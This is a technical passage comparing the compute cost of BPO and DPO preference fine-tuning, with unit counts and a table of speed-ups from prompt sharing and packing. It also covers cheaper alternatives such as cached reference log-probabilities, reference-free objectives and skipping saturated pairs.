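Thinking Machines' commercial training service, Tinker, already uses a two-pass method for custom losses, and its guide, *Custom Loss Functions*, gives DPO as one use. The server runs a forward pass and sends the log-probabilities to the user's computer, which calculates the loss and its slope with respect to each log-probability. The server then runs a second forward pass and a backward pass on a sum of the log-probabilities weighted by those slopes. According to the guide, this takes 1.5 times as much computation as an ordinary forward and backward pass, which matches the count for adapters (3 units instead of 2).

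Under BPO, all the slopes for one response in each pair would be zero. A user who programmed the two passes by hand could leave those responses out of the second pass and reduce the computation for each pair from 6 units to 4, not counting the reference model. But according to the guide, the two-pass method can take up to three times as long because of how the service schedules its work, so operation counts don't reliably predict training time.

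### Cost per pair and cost per gradient

A BPO update uses one response's gradient, while a DPO update uses two. In full training with stored reference values, BPO needs 4 units of compute for its one gradient, and DPO needs 6 for two, or 3 per gradient. If the reference model runs every time, BPO needs 6 units per gradient and DPO needs 4. The one-line version of BPO needs 6 units with stored values, twice as much as DPO for each gradient used.

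Using less compute per update therefore need not reduce the total compute for training. With stored reference values, BPO uses less compute than DPO only if it needs less than 1.5 times as many updates to reach the same result. For a pair with equally long gradients, where BPO behaves on average like DPO with half the β, BPO took 54 updates (216 units) to reach a margin of 20, while DPO took 42 (252 units). Halving DPO's β and doubling its learning rate reduced this to 27 updates, or 162 units. If BPO's learning rate could also be doubled, it would need only 108 units, a third less than DPO, provided that training stays stable with the larger steps.

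The saving disappears when the gradients differ enough in length. In the example with a rejected gradient three times as long as the chosen one and a cosine of 0.5, BPO increased the margin only 30% as fast as DPO with half the β. At that rate, BPO would need more than three times as many updates to reach the same margin, which would outweigh any saving in the table.

Producing the data also takes computation. Sun and colleagues sampled eight responses to each problem, which takes roughly 8 units of forward passes. Adding 2 units for stored reference values and two epochs of training gives a total of 22 units per pair for DPO and 18 for BPO, which is 18% less. The difference in running time is probably even smaller, because a model generates its responses one token at a time. Besta and colleagues identify generation as the bottleneck in reinforcement learning for language models, and it would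 also slow versions of DPO that generate new responses after every round.

### Cheaper ways to run DPO

Storing the reference log-probabilities saves no compute on the first pass through the data, since the reference model still has to score every response once. Over three epochs, the default in Hugging Face's trainer, storing them cuts DPO's compute from 24 units per pair to 20. Developers who try several values of β on the same data can reuse the stored log-probabilities for each one.

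The larger benefit may be lower memory use. Lambert writes that storing the values reduces peak memory use by 50%. That seems high for full training with Adam, where the policy's gradients and optimiser state alone take more memory than a frozen reference model. Fireworks AI, which sells model training, stores the values once at the start in its DPO code. A method that keeps replacing the reference model during training, like the resets Xu and colleagues tested, cannot rely on values stored at the start.

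Another way to reduce computation is to process the prompt once, rather than twice as ordinary DPO code does. Wang and Hegde put the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response into one sequence and stop the rejected response from attending to the chosen one. The log-probabilities stay the same, so the update does too. If the prompt has p tokens and each response has c, the number of tokens processed falls from 2(p + c) to p + 2c.

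Training speed was measured on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, with and without packing. Packing joins several pairs into one long sequence to avoid wasted space. The last column of the table gives the greatest speed-up that the token counts allow.

| Dataset | Prompt length / response length | Speed-up | Speed-up when both use packing | Limit from token count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.42 | 1.11× | 1.17× | 1.17× |
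| Capybara | 1.59 | 1.42× | 1.34× | 1.44× |
| HH-RLHF | 2.15 | 1.07× | 1.41× | 1.52× |
| MetaMath-DPO | 3.91 | 1.38× | 1.57× | 1.66× |
| Tulu-Helpsteer | 6.34 | 1.47× | 1.48× | 1.76× |
| TL;DR | 11.14 | 1.12× | 1.35× | 1.85× |

With stored reference values and no checkpointing, BPO would at best take 4 units instead of 6, a speed-up of 1.5×. Sharing the prompt saves more than this when the prompt is over twice as long as a response, at least by the count. It would save little on short mathematics problems with long solutions, where switching can save more.

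The two savings also overlap. When the responses share the prompt's computation, BPO can skip the backward pass over one response but not over the prompt, because the other response still needs the prompt's gradients. On pairs with MetaMath-DPO's typical ratio of prompt length to response length, BPO's saving would fall from 33% to 11%.

Packing alone made a bigger difference than either. On HH-RLHF, where the texts are short, it raised the speed of ordinary DPO from 34 to 110 pairs per second. On the other datasets, it made training 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast. Some of this gain may come from larger batches, since the runs without packing used only four pairs per processor.

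Some objectives remove the reference model. Together AI, another company that sells model training, offers this as a setting for DPO and also supports SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses length-normalised log-probabilities. By the unit count, removing the reference model reduces full training from 8 units to 6, the same as BPO's best case with a reference model, and leaves no stored values to manage. BPO can't do this because, without a reference model, the chosen response's score would be its log-probability, which is negative, and the rejected response's score would be −α times its log-probability, which is positive. The chosen response's score would always be lower, so BPO would never update a rejected response.

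Developers could also skip pairs that have saturated. With stored reference values, scoring a pair takes 2 units of compute and its backward passes take 4, so skipping the backward passes for half of the pairs lowers the average from 6 units to 4. This saves as much compute as BPO does, and the remaining pairs still use both gradients. Skipping doesn't change training with a hinge loss, because the skipped gradients are exactly zero, but it changes training slightly with DPO's logistic loss, where they are small but not zero.

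As with BPO, a saturated pair in an ordinary batch still goes through the backward pass. Scoring every pair first and rerunning only the unsaturated ones takes 2 units of compute for each saturated pair and 8 for each of the others, so it saves compute only when more than a third of the pairs have saturated.
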